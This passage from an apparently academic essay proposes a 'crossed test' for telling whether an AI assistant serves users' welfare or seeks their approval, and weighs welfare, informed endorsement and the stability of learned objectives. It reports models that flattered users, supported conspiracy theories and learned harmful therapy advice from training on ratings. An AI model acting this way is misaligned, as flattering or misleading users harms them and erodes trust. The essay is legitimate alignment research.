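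A crossed test that worked on one kind of planted model might therefore fail on another, or on a model that learned to seek approval through ordinary training. Calibrating the test would require models trained in several ways. It would also require verifying their motives, as Marks and colleagues did, because a model can flatter its users without estimating what they will like.

### Disagreement about what counts as welfare

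*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer a chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being, but acknowledges that people disagree about what well-being is. Some traditions emphasise pleasure and others the development of a person's abilities. An athlete, for example, may feel pain during training and be glad of it later. Effects on well-being can also take weeks or years to appear, which makes them much harder to train a model on than immediate ratings.

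The crossed test needs agreed labels for welfare, and many cases are clear on any plausible account of it. A fatal overdose is bad for someone who wants to live, and so is losing all one's savings by misreading the rent. Researchers could have people with different views of well-being judge each case and keep only those on which they agree. The result would then apply only to clear cases, and a model that protects its users from overdoses might still flatter them about their poetry.

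Researchers could also avoid choosing an account of welfare by using the model's own judgement as the label, much as Choi and colleagues did for beliefs about nationality. They would then be testing whether the model acts on what it takes to be good for the user, even if it is mistaken. In a separate conversation, they would describe the user's situation and ask what would be best for that person. This question should come from someone with no stake in the answer, because a model that aims to please would otherwise adapt its judgement too. If the model then gave the user advice that it had judged to be worse, researchers could see the conflict without a theory of well-being, though they would still need one to decide whether a model that acts on its own view of welfare benefits its users.

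### What a fully informed user would endorse

Welfare and approval may both be the wrong target. For example, two people whose cafés will probably fail might both want encouragement. One has misread the rent, while the other understands the odds and accepts the likely loss because running a café for a year matters more to them than the money.

| User | Approves of encouragement now | Would endorse it if fully informed | Good for their savings |
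|---|---|---|---|
| Has misread the rent | Yes | No | No |
| Knows and accepts the odds | Yes | Yes | No |

A test that measured welfare by users' savings would give the same result for these two people. It would classify an assistant that helped the second person as a pleaser, and an assistant that tried to stop both as caring. *Informed endorsement*, meaning what users would approve of if they understood the consequences and had time to reflect, distinguishes the two cases. It lets an assistant correct a mistake without overruling a considered choice, and it seems the better standard for most personal decisions. An acute crisis is an exception, and Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come first there.

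Regret offers a partial measure of informed endorsement. In the Claude conversations, some people who had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by the model later expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on conspiracy theories supported by the model still believed them and expressed no regret. An assistant can therefore win a user's lasting endorsement by misleading them. The endorsement would count as informed only if it rested on information from sources the assistant doesn't control.

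Researchers can also change the question they ask raters. In an experiment described in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 198 people compared pairs of answers to personal questions. One group chose by immediate preference and the other by which answer would better serve self-discovery. If people's choices differ between two such instructions, researchers can use the differences as conflict cases without needing an outside judge of welfare. However, raters who reflect for a few seconds are still far from fully informed.

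People can also endorse a kind of response in advance. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think with them or challenge them, and letting them overrule any challenge. Someone who had asked to be challenged might dislike criticism of their café at the time, but an assistant that gave it would be following their instructions. Adding such cases to the crossed test would help distinguish an assistant that respects users' choices from one that seeks their approval.

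However, informed endorsement is a hypothetical standard, since nobody can observe what a fully informed user would say. The information might also change the person. Someone whose café had failed might judge the risk very differently from someone about to open one, and it isn't obvious that the first person should decide for the second.

### Attitudes that training leaves open

The crossed test assumes that there is a definite dependence to find. A model that has rarely faced a conflict between welfare and approval may not have a stable one. When the two agree, A equals W, and the formula for the imaginary policies becomes

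log-odds = aW + bW = (a + b)W

When welfare and approval favour the same response, only the sum of a and b affects behaviour. The adviser and the pleaser both have a sum of 2.25, as does a policy with a = b = 1.125, so training that included only such cases would reward all three equally. Given a weak plan and a hopeful user, the third policy would have log-odds of zero and encourage the user half the time. Which of these policies a real model resembles could depend on incidental details of its training, and might differ between subjects.

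Marks and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, which is that developers can train a model to behave in specific ways but lack control over what objectives it learns as a result. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. For example, a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when writing code.

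This objection limits what the test could establish, but researchers can measure how much a model's attitude to its users varies. They could estimate a and b separately for business, health and friendship, and again after rewording the questions. In another invented example, if a were 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 for the three subjects, that would suggest a fairly stable concern for welfare. Values of 3.5, 0.2 and 2.3 have the same average but would suggest that the model has no single attitude to its users.

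Even a stable result might not hold after further training. The model that Williams and colleagues started with had already had safety training and gave almost no harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it learned to give it within a few rounds of training on user ratings. Their results can't show whether the model already depended partly on approval or whether the new training created that dependence. Repeating the crossed test after each round would help tell which. If b were high before the harmful answers appeared, the dependence would have come first, and a test at the start could have provided a warning. If b rose only as the answers changed, the original model's low b would have been accurate but would not have predicted the change.
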